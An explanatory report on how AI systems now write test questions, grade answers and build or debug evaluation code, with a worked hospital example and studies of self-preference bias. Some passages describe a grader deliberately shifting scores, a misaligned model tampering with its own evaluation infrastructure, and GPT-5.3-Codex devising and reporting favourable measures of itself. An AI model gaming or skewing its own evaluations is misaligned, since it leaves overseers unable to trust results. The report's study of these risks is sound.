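# AI Systems as Builders of AI Evaluations: Uses, Failures and Safeguards

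## The stages of an AI evaluation and where AI systems do the work

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. Most of these models are language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers evaluate a model before they release it, and governments, customers and independent testing groups run their own evaluations. People use the results to decide whether to buy, release or restrict a model.

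An evaluation pipeline is the series of stages that leads from a question about a model to a published answer. The stages are stating a claim, collecting test questions, programming the software that puts them to the model, grading the answers, analysing the grades and writing a report. A few years ago people did nearly all of this work. Language models now take part at every stage, and sometimes the model doing the work is also the one being tested. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed in 2026 that it had used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the infrastructure for that model's own evaluations.

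### One small evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to summarise discharge letters, which doctors write when a patient goes home. A summary that drops a change of medication could hurt someone. Two models are on offer, A and B, and the hospital hires an evaluator to compare them. (The evaluator is the person or organisation responsible for the evaluation, as distinct from any model that helps with it.)

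The evaluator first needs a claim that a test could refute, such as "Model A's summaries keep every medication change in at least 95% of letters" rather than "Model A is good at medical summaries." The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, asks evaluators in its *Best Practice* on automated evaluations to settle why they are testing and exactly what they are measuring before they develop or run anything. People, such as hospital staff in this example, still set the claim because they know what they are worried about. They may ask a chatbot to look for weaknesses in the wording.

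The next stage is to prepare the test items. Here, each item is a letter with a list of the medication changes in it. Clinicians would once have written both, or the evaluator would have taken them from a public collection. A language model can now produce a thousand fictional letters with their lists, and clinicians check a sample. The evaluator should reserve some of the letters for the final score, to avoid fitting the model's instructions to the letters that decide it. The Network suggests using a handful of items for first experiments and 70–80% for tuning the instructions, and keeping 20–30% unseen until the final run. A language model can also do the tuning, by proposing and testing new wordings. In this example, 200 letters remain for the final run.

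The harness is the code that presents each letter to the model, collects the summary, and records and scores the outcome. If the model under test is an agent, which can take actions such as running programs, the harness also carries out those actions in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can do no damage. Testing groups used to write harnesses from scratch, but many now start from Inspect, a toolkit that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made freely available in May 2024. A companion collection holds more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, dropped its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect. AISI points out that, besides a toolkit, researchers need a safe place to run untrusted code, a system that controls and records their requests to model providers, and computers to host models. It adds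 that most teams build all this alone and rarely document it. AI coding agents have quickly moved into this programming work.

A harness can have errors that are not visible in the average score. If the code cuts every letter off after two pages, and doctors list medication on page three, both models will fail on those letters because the medication list was cut off. The Network therefore recommends doing small trial runs before the full one and comparing the scores with those that other people have published.

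Then someone has to grade 200 summaries from each model. A few lines of code could grade a multiple-choice test, but not these summaries, because good summaries can differ in wording. A pharmacist could check each one against the list using a rubric, a written guide to what earns a pass. Today, evaluators usually use an AI grader, a language model that receives the letter, the list, the summary and the rubric, and returns a verdict. The Network treats this as normal practice, but says that people should grade a representative sample to estimate how often the AI grader is wrong, and that the evaluator should keep the grader's logs along with those of the model under test. The Network also warns that automation creates pressure to measure whatever a machine can score. For example, an AI grader can easily count missing drugs, but it is harder to score whether a worried relative could follow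 the summary, so evaluators are more likely to leave that out of the test.

In the analysis stage, the evaluator turns verdicts into a finding. If Model A passes on a share *p* of *n* letters, the standard error of that share is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). For 90% of 200 letters, this is about two percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly lie between 86% and 94%. The evaluator also reads transcripts, the records of what each model received and produced, to find out why summaries failed. Language models now do much of this reading, scanning for cheating, refusals, and signs of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. AI agents also write the statistical code and suggest how to interpret its output.

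Even when a human analyst formally makes the choices, an AI agent may heavily influence them. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent was randomly assigned an option to favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Because the assignment was random, the analysts' prior opinions can't explain so high a figure. Their task was not a model evaluation, but evaluators make similar choices, such as whether to exclude a failed run or how to score a summary that names the right drug but the wrong dose.

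Finally, the evaluator writes a report, often with a language model drafting text and charts from the logs, and the hospital decides. Developers publish their own reports, called system cards, with each major model, and larger decisions depend on them. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models, including the risk from AI automating AI research. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities and risks, examined that part in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. When a judgement is that close to the threshold, a modest error at any earlier stage of evaluation could change it.

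### How much of the work AI does at a leading developer

The public figures cover all of AI development, not just evaluation, and the most detailed come from Anthropic. In 2026 the company said Claude wrote 80% of its code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Harnesses are code, so Claude probably writes most of them too, unless Anthropic's evaluation teams work very differently from their colleagues.

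Anthropic proposed a measure of who directs the work, which lines of code don't show, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to a Reuters story published by KSL, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work and ran none of it with full autonomy.

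The method behind the 26% matters here, because it is itself an evaluation pipeline with AI in it. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), described the steps:

1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026.
2. It arranged them in a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level.
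3. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed.
4. A separate Claude model assigned each an automation level, on a scale from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop) that the research group Epoch AI devised.

A Claude model gathered the evidence on how much work Claude does, and another Claude model graded it. The figure may still be right, but a reader would want to know how often people would assign the same level to the same tasks.

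To measure from outside how much AI speeds up AI development, a small METR team spent 11 weeks on internal performance data, staffing figures, surveys and interviews with roughly 15 employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current speed-up. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when the comparison includes models from other developers. METR also reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

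*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says that knowledge of this subject depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Anthropic's figures are much better than nothing, but they come from one company, which chose what to count.

### Why evaluators delegate

Evaluators use AI systems to read transcripts largely because there is too much text for people to read. In 2026 METR investigated a hack that involved a swarm of AI agents and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the agents left behind about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or about 50 hours of reading at an ordinary pace. Even at that length per transcript, one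 person would need more than thirty years of full-time work to read them all. METR spent about $400,000 on having AI agents read them instead. Anthropic's monitoring system flags around 100,000 transcripts of the company's own agents' work each week for a closer look, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer, IT之家 reported.

AI checking has also become much cheaper. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested language models on finding errors in policy research papers, a task close to reviewing an evaluation report. The lowest price at which a model would catch half of the errors fell about 90-fold in a year.

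Evaluations need to be built quickly because models outgrow them. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes a benchmark on reproducing results where AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024. Fifteen months later they had saturated it, meaning that they scored too high for the test to separate strong models. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview handled tasks of "at least" 16 hours, because measuring anything longer would have required new tasks. A skilled person needs days to try out a single task of that length.

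AI systems do not necessarily do this work as well as people do. Epoch AI, whose business includes running benchmarks, graded models on jobs its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A November follow-up, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, covered six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Evaluators who delegate to AI today often accept somewhat worse work because it would otherwise not get done.

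### Four ways an AI contributor can distort a result

"Somewhat worse" covers several different problems, and they do very different things to a score. The hospital's AI grader can illustrate each.

- Random error is a mistake with no pattern to it: the grader misreads a dose in one summary from Model A and in another from Model B.
- Self-preference is a grader's tendency to score its own outputs, or those of its close relatives, higher than their quality warrants: Model A, as grader, forgives omissions in Model A's summaries that it marks down in Model B's.
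- Correlated error is the tendency of two models to be wrong on the same items more often than chance predicts: Model A tends to leave out drugs that the doctor has stopped, and the grader tends not to notice when such a drug is missing.
- Strategic influence is a model shifting the result on purpose: the grader passes bad summaries because passing them will get Model A the contract.

Random error is the easiest kind to tolerate. Suppose Model A truly passes 90% of letters and Model B 80%, and the grader reverses one verdict in ten at random. Model A's measured score is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, and Model B's is 74%. Model A is still ahead, but by eight points instead of ten. In general, if the grader reverses a share *e* of verdicts, the expected gap shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2*e* and keeps its direction as long as *e* is below one half. Grading more letters makes the smaller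 gap easier to detect. Random error is a bigger problem when the claim depends on a fixed threshold. A model that truly keeps every medication change in 97% of letters would score about 88% with this grader and miss the hospital's 95% threshold.

Adding more letters to the test doesn't correct for self-preference. If both models truly pass 80% of the time, but the grader wrongly passes a quarter of Model A's failures, Model A scores 85% and has a false five-point lead, whether the test has 200 letters or 200,000. Correlated error can have the same effect if the grader shares Model A's blind spot but not Model B's. If all three share the same blind spot, both scores rise together, the comparison looks fair, and the hospital chooses between two models that are worse than they appear.

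Strategic influence can push a score up or down, depending on what the result will lead to. A model might raise a score that would win a contract and lower one that would bring restrictions. Strategic influence is also the hardest to estimate from a sample, because a contributor that behaves well on the items people check and badly on the rest would look accurate.

Random errors in grading cancel out because the grader makes hundreds of separate judgements. The harness runs the same code on every item, so a single accidental bug affects them all. If the code trims long answers and Model A writes longer summaries than Model B, the bug pushes the comparison in one direction, as a bias would.

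### How close the contributor is to the model under test

These distortions depend partly on how closely the model that did the work is related to the model under test. A same-family model comes from the same developer and line as the model under test, or was trained on that model's outputs.

| Who grades Model A's summaries | Main worries |
|---|---|
| Model A itself | All four distortions, with self-preference and shared blind spots at their most likely |
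| A same-family model, such as Model A's predecessor | The same four, probably weaker, though nobody should assume so without measuring |
| Another developer's model | Random error, and correlated error where the two developers trained on similar data |
| No model: a pharmacist, or a simple program that people wrote | Human mistakes and human biases |

The boundaries between the table's rows are less firm than they look. Some developers train models on the outputs of other companies' models, not always openly, so a grader from another developer may still be related to the model it grades. An analyst who works with an AI agent does not belong in the bottom row, because the analysts in Anthropic's trial followed their agent's preference 86% of the time.

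Closeness can also differ between stages of one evaluation. The hospital's evaluator might have a pharmacist grade every summary by hand, but use Model A's predecessor to write the letters and a coding agent from Model A's developer to build the harness. A report that mentions only the pharmacist would leave out most of the places where a model could have affected the score.

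## Test questions written by language models

In 2022 Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, an early large-scale attempt to have a language model write safety tests. One of its datasets has about 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories, such as seeking wealth or power. People wrote about a third of them and a language model wrote the rest. One question is whether the model will ever be advanced enough to check its own code without a human double-checking it. The answer "Of course, let's start doing that today" counts as power-seeking.

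The researchers gave the writing model a description of each behaviour and a few examples, and asked for one new question at a time. In a separate request, a model decided which answer showed the behaviour. Crowd workers then spot-checked the results.

*Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, a project from the summer 2024 cohort of the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, tested newer models on existing questions that people and a model had written about the same behaviours. Claude 3 Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. The gap was largest for power-seeking, but it still averaged 23 percentage points across behaviours for Haiku and 14 for GPT-3.5.

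The model-written questions were not obviously worse. An AI grader rated their quality 8.1 out of 10, compared with 7.2 for the human-written ones, and the project found faults in both sets. But if one set produces a result of 25% and the other 88%, they probably don't measure the same tendency. The project reduced the average gap to two or three points by generating new questions with a 2024 model, but only after telling that model which topics the human writers had covered. Much of the difference therefore seems to have come from the questions' topics.

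### How a model writes a test set today

Newer methods add more planning before the model writes anything and more filtering afterwards. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared eight language models as question writers in fields such as computer science and medicine. It first condensed a human-made test into a "domain card", which serves as the specification and lists the topics, the usual terms and some example questions.

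The writing model then receives a request for a batch of questions, with quotas for each topic, format and difficulty level, and for deliberately tricky items. It returns each question with a reference answer and a short explanation. A program counts the missing questions and requests more until the quotas are met.

Next, a program removes malformed items, and a panel of ten or twelve models answers the rest. A separate AI grader receives the question, the reference answer and some of the panel's answers, and flags items that are ambiguous or badly posed, or that have the wrong reference answer. This process left 14,893 of the 16,669 items. Among the six models that wrote questions in every field, filtering removed between 3.5% (GPT-5 mini) and 14.1% (Qwen3-Next) of each model's questions.

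Finally, two people checked a sample of 150 items. At least one of them found a fatal flaw in five (3.4%) of the 146 items that both finished. They agreed poorly on finer ratings, such as how ambiguous a question was.

In this method, the model that writes the question also writes the answer key. *DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026) avoids this by computing the answer before writing the question. Its program picks an item and a fact about it, such as Mount Fuji and its elevation, from the public database Wikidata. Ordinary code computes a quantity from the data, such as the air pressure at the summit. A language model then writes a question that asks for the pressure and describes the mountain through clues without naming it.

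Code checks that the calculation can be repeated and that neither the name nor the answer appears in the question. The model that wrote the question then tries to answer it, first from memory and then with a browser and a Python interpreter, and the program discards the question if the model succeeds too often. A last filter removes near-duplicates.

### Do models score higher on tests they wrote?

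When a language model writes test questions, they may suit that model. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in translation, both when a model only wrote the test and when it also graded it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts for each language pair, and all three models translated every text. Xu and colleagues told the models to vary the topics, lengths and styles of the texts. Four of the pairs were from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, which models know less well, into English, and two were from English into Bemba and Aymara.

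To separate the bias from writing from the bias from grading, they ran three versions:

- Writing only: the model writes the texts, and MetricX-QE, a separate program that scores translations, does the grading.
- Grading only: the texts come from FLORES-200, a human-written collection, and the model grades the translations.
- Both: the model writes the texts and grades the translations.

They converted all scores to ranks, where 1 is best. A model's bias is the average rank it gets on its own test minus the average rank it gets on the other two models' tests, so a negative number means that its own test favours it. On tests that Claude wrote and graded, for example, Claude's average rank was 1.12. It was 1.56 on Gemini's tests and 1.78 on GPT's, which average 1.67, so Claude's bias was 1.12 − 1.67 = −0.55. The averages for the four pairs into English were:

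| Model | Writing only | Grading only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.124 | −0.302 | −0.261 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.239 | −0.443 | −0.294 |
| Claude Opus 4 | −0.093 | −0.303 | −0.550 |

Writing the test gave each model some advantage even when an outside program did the grading. The bias was significantly larger for all three models when they also graded. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, but the table only partly supports this, because Gemini and GPT showed more bias when they only graded than when they did both. The grading-only texts came from a different source, so the grading-only results aren't strictly comparable with the others.

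The bias was large enough to change the winner. Each model came first on its own test, so a customer who relied on Claude's test would have chosen Claude, which came last on the other two. The figures somewhat overstate each model's bias because the comparison tests are also biased. If Gemini's test unfairly lifts Gemini, it also pushes Claude down.

A model translates its own texts better partly because it avoids writing what it can't translate. Texts were easier to translate when the model also had to write a reference translation for each one. But the bias remained when the models wrote only the texts. Xu and colleagues point to repetition as another explanation. Each model's texts resembled one another, even on unrelated topics, more than they resembled the other models' texts. About 22% of Gemini's texts in Bemba and Aymara got stuck repeating the same phrase. One Aymara text about mobile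 phones repeated a single word dozens of times, and Gemini fluently translated the whole string as "various other activities". Such texts can't be the full explanation, since none of Claude's texts got stuck and Claude had the largest bias when it wrote and graded.

More varied texts brought the bias closer to zero for all three models, but by different amounts. From each model's 200 texts, the researchers took the 50 most alike, the 50 least alike and 50 at random. When MetricX-QE did the grading, the bias went from −0.240 on the most similar texts to −0.170 on the most varied ones for Gemini, from −0.296 to −0.195 for GPT, and from −0.205 to +0.045 for Claude. When the models also did the grading, the improvement was larger for Gemini (−0.400 to −0.250), smaller for Claude (−0.685 to −0.600) and very small for GPT (−0.280 to −0.265).

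The language had a larger effect. For translation out of English, the bias never exceeded 0.15 in either direction. In another experiment, the models wrote and graded prompts for a chatbot. Gemini and Claude showed almost no bias in English and Korean, but in Bemba their biases were −0.385 and −0.180. GPT's bias was about −0.2 in all three languages. The three models also agreed on how to rank three weaker models that had not written or graded any of the test.

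### When a program decides the answer

*SemVerBench* (Chen and Liu, 2026) found no significant advantage for models on their own questions. It tests a routine programming task, deciding whether a software package's version meets a stated requirement. For example, version 1.0.5 does not satisfy ">1" in Cargo, the package manager for the Rust language, because ">1" there means 2.0.0 or later. Models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families each proposed a quarter of the 240 items, and the last quarter came from official test suites. Chen and Liu discarded the models' suggested answers. Two independently written programs computed each answer instead, and an item stayed in the test only if they agreed.

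Six models then took the test. Five did better on items from their own family than on items from the other two, but none of these differences was significant. GPT-4.1 had the largest of these gaps, scoring 84% on its own family's items and 74% on the others (p ≈ 0.10). The sixth model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did significantly worse on its own family's items (70%) than on the others (84%).

This is weak evidence that the advantage doesn't exist, because each model answered only 60 items from its own family and 120 from the others. At 80% accuracy, the standard error of the difference is √(0.8 × 0.2/60 + 0.8 × 0.2/120), or about six points, so a gap smaller than about 12 points would not be significant, and a five-point advantage could easily be missed.

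However, the five positive gaps may not be due to favouritism. If Gemini wrote the hardest items, its score on its own items would fall, and the Claude and GPT models would look better on theirs by comparison. Zheng and colleagues give the same warning about their computer science questions, where GPT models did 2.6 points better on their own family's items and Claude did 9.1 points worse on its own.

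Xu and colleagues studied translation, which has no single right answer, so a model's stylistic habits could affect its translations, its grades or both. In *SemVerBench*, the correct answer doesn't depend on style. But a checkable answer protects a test only if it doesn't come from the model that wrote the questions.

In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write questions and answer keys for tests of mathematics and language understanding. To adjust for differences in difficulty between tests, they divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models. On average, a model's relative score was 0.103 higher on its own mathematics test than on a human-made one, and 0.058 higher in language understanding.

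They then tested three changes separately. A model either reworded human-written questions, chose the topics, or supplied the answers to human-written questions. Supplying the answers accounted for 67% of the combined effect in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. A model tends to make the same mistake when it writes the answer key as when it takes the test, so it gets credit for that mistake. Wording and choice of topic each added about 0.02 in mathematics and less than 0.01 in language understanding. Chen and Liu's design allows only these two effects, and 60 items are far too few to detect them.

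Using several models to write the questions is an effective remedy. Yuan and colleagues had the models correct one another's answer keys by comparing answers, mixed their questions, and gave more weight to models whose results agreed with the pool. The average advantage fell from 0.113 to 0.009, with about 30% more computation. In mathematics, most of the improvement came from mixing the questions.

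### Wrong reference answers and other faults

About 12% of the answer keys in Yuan and colleagues' study were wrong, ranging from 7% for the best question-writing model to 18% for the worst. These figures are estimates because another language model, o3-mini, judged the keys. On a test with 12% wrong keys, a model that answers every question correctly scores 88%, while the model that wrote the keys could score 100% by repeating its mistakes.

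Human audits of AI-written training data have found similar error rates. *X-Coder* (2026) reports that 12.7% of the reference solutions in a sample of 150 programming tasks were wrong. In *MeditronFO* (2026), a clinician found factual errors in 10% of 60 medical items and ambiguous questions in 17%. People who build a test may check it more carefully than they would training data, but they can't assume that the model made fewer mistakes when writing it.

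Questions can still be faulty when code computes the answers. Human annotators rejected 24% of the 354 questions that Lee and colleagues generated. Of the 86 rejected questions, 30 relied on outdated or incorrect database entries, mostly about company finances, and 24 had descriptions that were ambiguous or fitted more than one thing. In another 19, the language model had invented or overstated a fact. For instance, the database recorded that a compound had been found in an organism, and the model wrote that the organism produced it.

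AI checkers miss many of these faults. Two AI graders reviewed the items in *MeditronFO*, and each caught three of the six factual errors the clinician had found. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes an automated check on test questions machine-translated into Indian languages. Native speakers rejected 26.9% of a sample that the check had accepted and found nothing wrong with 45% of the items it had repeatedly rejected.

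Automated checks are more useful for deciding what people should review. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) ran five copies of an AI auditor over 1,047 answers in a test of medical calculations. At least four of the five copies marked the answer as suspicious 26.6% of the time, and physicians then ruled on disputed cases.

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) used 114 models' results on seven tests to look for bad items. Item response theory estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together, so it can identify questions on which strong models are marked wrong more often than weak ones. Of the flagged items, 81% had a wrong or subjective answer, compared with 3% of the rest. Land also warns that people build new tests out of old ones and copy the errors along with the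 questions.

The amount of human review varies widely between tests. For *SkillGenBench* (2026), reviewers inspected all 678 generated tasks and kept 187 (28%). *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) combined human review with automatic checks and kept 88.5% of 2,610 items. The lower share kept for *SkillGenBench* could reflect stricter reviewers as much as worse questions. *The First Step of Decision Making* (2026) used much less review, with one annotator checking 30 items for each generation task. Even if a reviewer finds nothing wrong in 30 items, the true fault rate could be about 10%, since a test with that many faults would still produce a clean sample 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04).

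### Narrow and repetitive questions

A test can also be too narrow when every answer is right. In the 2022 dataset, a simple statistical boundary could separate the human-written power-seeking questions from the model-written ones with 99% accuracy. *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* notes, though, that people had trouble telling them apart. All three models in Xu and colleagues' study used a less varied vocabulary in Bemba and Aymara than human writers did.

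Filtering reduces some kinds of repetition more than others. Lee and colleagues' questions were more diverse than three human-made tests on a measure of meaning, but were the least diverse of the four sets on a measure of repeated wording, which isn't surprising for questions built from templates.

Near-duplicate questions make a result look more certain than it is. Suppose the hospital's 200 letters describe only 20 situations, each written ten times with different names. If a model handles all ten versions the same way, the test has only 20 independent results. The standard error on a 90% score is then nearly seven percentage points, instead of the two it would be with 200 independent results.

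### Can a model write questions that it can't answer?

When a model has to supply the answers to the questions it writes, its own ability limits how hard those questions can reliably be. The panel in Zheng and colleagues' study answered 85–91% of the computer science questions correctly, depending on which model had written them, which leaves little room to separate the strongest models. But writing good questions and answering them are partly separate skills, with a correlation of only 0.37 between them in the study.

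The limit mostly goes away when the answer comes from a source other than the model writing the question. The models tested in *SemVerBench* scored 93–99% on the official items, which may have been in their training data, but only 70–90% on the items that language models proposed. Lee and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to write questions that it couldn't reliably solve itself. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the six models they tested, correctly answered only 20% of the questions that passed human review.

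These questions were hard mainly because the facts were obscure. The models usually identified the right mountain or company but recalled an approximate figure instead of the exact one, and they seldom got the arithmetic wrong. Questions written this way may therefore not test difficult reasoning. An expert also still has to supply the answer when no program can compute it, such as whether a discharge summary would mislead a tired doctor.

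### Keeping only the questions that models fail

Many test builders make a test harder by discarding questions that current models can already answer. *HeurekaBench* (2026), a test of AI systems as scientific assistants, dropped every multiple-choice question that both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 got right, then manually checked the rest for hallucinations.

The manual search matters because this kind of filter concentrates errors. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 generated questions have wrong answer keys, and that a good model answers 80% of the other 900 correctly. If the filter removes every question where the model's answer matches the key, it leaves 180 sound questions and nearly all of the 100 bad ones. The test now looks very hard, but its error rate has risen from 10% to about 36%.

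*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined questions from published cybersecurity tests where at least half of the models had chosen the same "wrong" answer. The answer key was wrong for 23.8% of these questions and right for 65.4%, with most of the others uncertain. Most of the questions had therefore fooled the models, but an evaluator who kept them all would also have kept many wrong answer keys. Zheng and colleagues found that the writers with more invalid items also tended to produce questions that were worse at telling strong models from weak ones.

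The choice of filter model also affects which models score well. When Lee and colleagues filtered the same generated questions with two different models, gpt-oss-120b left 113 questions and Llama 4 Maverick left 193, with 89 in common. A test made of questions that one model fails is likely to be hardest for that model and models related to it, whereas writing the answer key gives a model an advantage. This may partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did significantly worse than Claude Opus 4.6 on the finished test while the older Llama 4 Maverick roughly tied with it, although the models differ in many other ways.

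## Evaluation code written and repaired by AI agents

Even a test with perfect questions gives a wrong score if the harness mishandles the answers. A person or AI agent writing a harness has to decide how long the model may work on each task, whether it can retry after a failure, how the code finds the final answer in a page of text, and which runs count toward the average. Readers can't tell from the published score alone which choices were made.

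### Small settings that change a score

Suppose a coding test has 500 tasks. A model passes 350 and fails 100, and the other 50 runs hit the time limit. If timeouts count as failures, the score is 350/500, or 70%. If the harness drops them, the score is 350/450, or 77.8%. Either rule can be reasonable. A customer who wouldn't wait any longer than the limit should count a timeout as a failure, but runs that stalled because the provider's servers were overloaded are weak evidence about the model.

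The rule can also change which model ranks higher. A second model that passes 360 tasks, fails 140 and never times out scores 72% either way. That puts it two points ahead of the first model if timeouts count as failures, and almost six points behind if they are excluded. The difference in the code may be a single line that skips runs without a result, which a reviewer could easily mistake for a routine bug fix.

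Retries can have an even larger effect. If each attempt has an independent 70% chance of success and the harness allows a second attempt after every failure, the score rises from 70% to 91% (1 − 0.3²). The real increase is usually smaller, because a model tends to fail the same hard tasks again.

The harness then has to parse the response to find the answer. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mathematics test whose code requires the answer to begin with "Answer:". A model that solves the problem but ends with "so x is 4" gets no credit. The paper cites earlier work in which hidden assumptions about format made scores 5.3% too low.

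Evaluators also differ on which tasks to include. SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real bugs in open-source software, has 500 tasks, but the scores on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page cover only the 484 that Epoch has validated on its own infrastructure. A model that passes 387 of these 484 would score 80%. On the full set, it could score anywhere from 77.4% to 80.6%, depending on how many of the 16 missing tasks it passed.

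Anthropic used two rules for suspect answers on BrowseComp, a web-search test, according to the changelog of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. An improved check had found that the model reached some answers in unintended ways. Anthropic marked three such answers by a single agent as wrong. For 11 flagged answers by several agents working together, it blocked the leaked material and reran the questions, and the agents got eight right. Both scores fell by 0.24 points, but the multi-agent score would have fallen by about 0.9 points if Anthropic had marked all 11 answers wrong.

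When the model under test is an agent, the harness includes a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and feeds the results back to it. Anthropic ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex with two scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. The model scored 57.5% with the scaffold Anthropic used for Claude and 64.7% with OpenAI's own. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65.4%, which is 7.9 points above the first score and 0.7 above the second. Anthropic used the higher GPT-5.2-Codex score in its summary table.

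An average over several models can hide this effect. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a test of scientific work, compared Anthropic's Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex as scaffolds. In biology the average scores were nearly the same, 40.5 and 41.5. But GLM-5.3-Flash scored 43.5 in Claude Code and 34.3 in Codex, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 21.2 in Claude Code and 36.5 in Codex. GLM was 22 points ahead of Gemini in Claude Code but two points behind it in Codex.

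### Models that debugged their own evaluations

In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used the model extensively, through Claude Code, to debug the model's own evaluations, analyse results and fix problems when time was short. In a short section on "evaluation integrity under time pressure", Anthropic wrote that "the evaluation process itself increasingly relies on our models".

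Anthropic warned that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, could influence the infrastructure that measures its capabilities. It also warned that, because development timelines are so short, teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". This could cause problems even if the model is not misaligned, since ordinary mistakes would get through too.

The company did not consider the risk significant for Opus 4.6. It argued that its current training methods are unlikely to produce models with dangerous, coherent goals of their own. It also said it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6, although it had to rely on evaluations to look for them. It said it was monitoring the risk and developing mitigations.

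The section doesn't specify which evaluations Claude worked on, how staff reviewed its changes or how many they kept. An outsider can't tell whether Claude fixed a few crashes or rewrote the scoring rules.

When a test informs a safety decision, a harness error that lowers the score is often more dangerous than one that raises it. Anthropic uses some tests to rule out dangerous capabilities, so a bug that made a capable model look weak could help clear it. This probably didn't happen in the tests of automated AI research, because Opus 4.6 had already reached most of the score thresholds below which the capability could be ruled out. Anthropic instead relied mainly on staff impressions, including a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher. Still, an experimental scaffold more than doubled the model's performance on one of these tests,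 a much larger effect than most bugs would have.

OpenAI presented a similar practice as good news in the same month. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) reported that the Codex team had used early versions of the model to debug its own training, manage its deployment, and diagnose test results and evaluations.

In one case, a researcher wanted to know how much more work GPT-5.3-Codex was getting done per turn. The model devised simple text-matching rules to count clarifying questions, positive and negative replies from users, and signs of progress. It ran them on all the session logs and reported that users were happier and that it was making more progress. The model therefore chose the measure, programmed it and interpreted the result in an evaluation of itself. Text-matching rules are crude and could, for example, count a sarcastic "great, thanks" as praise. OpenAI gave no figure for the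 accuracy of these rules.

Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) said headlines claiming that "Codex built itself" were overstated, because some other software companies already used AI for similar jobs, such as debugging and handling test results. If so, other AI developers probably use their models on their own evaluations too, whether or not they disclose it.

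Before staff could widely use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic held its first 24-hour alignment review to gain assurance that the model would not damage internal infrastructure, which presumably includes evaluation code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, from April, describes this review but has no separate section on evaluation code written or repaired by AI agents. In the later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

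### Faults in code that people wrote

The best-documented faults in evaluation code are not the work of AI agents. Zhu and colleagues drew up a checklist for tests of AI agents and applied it to ten popular ones, which human research teams had built. Seven had faults in how they judged success, and seven had faults in the tasks or their set-up. The same researchers also corrected CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test. These are some of the larger errors they measured:

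| Test | Fault | Effect on scores |
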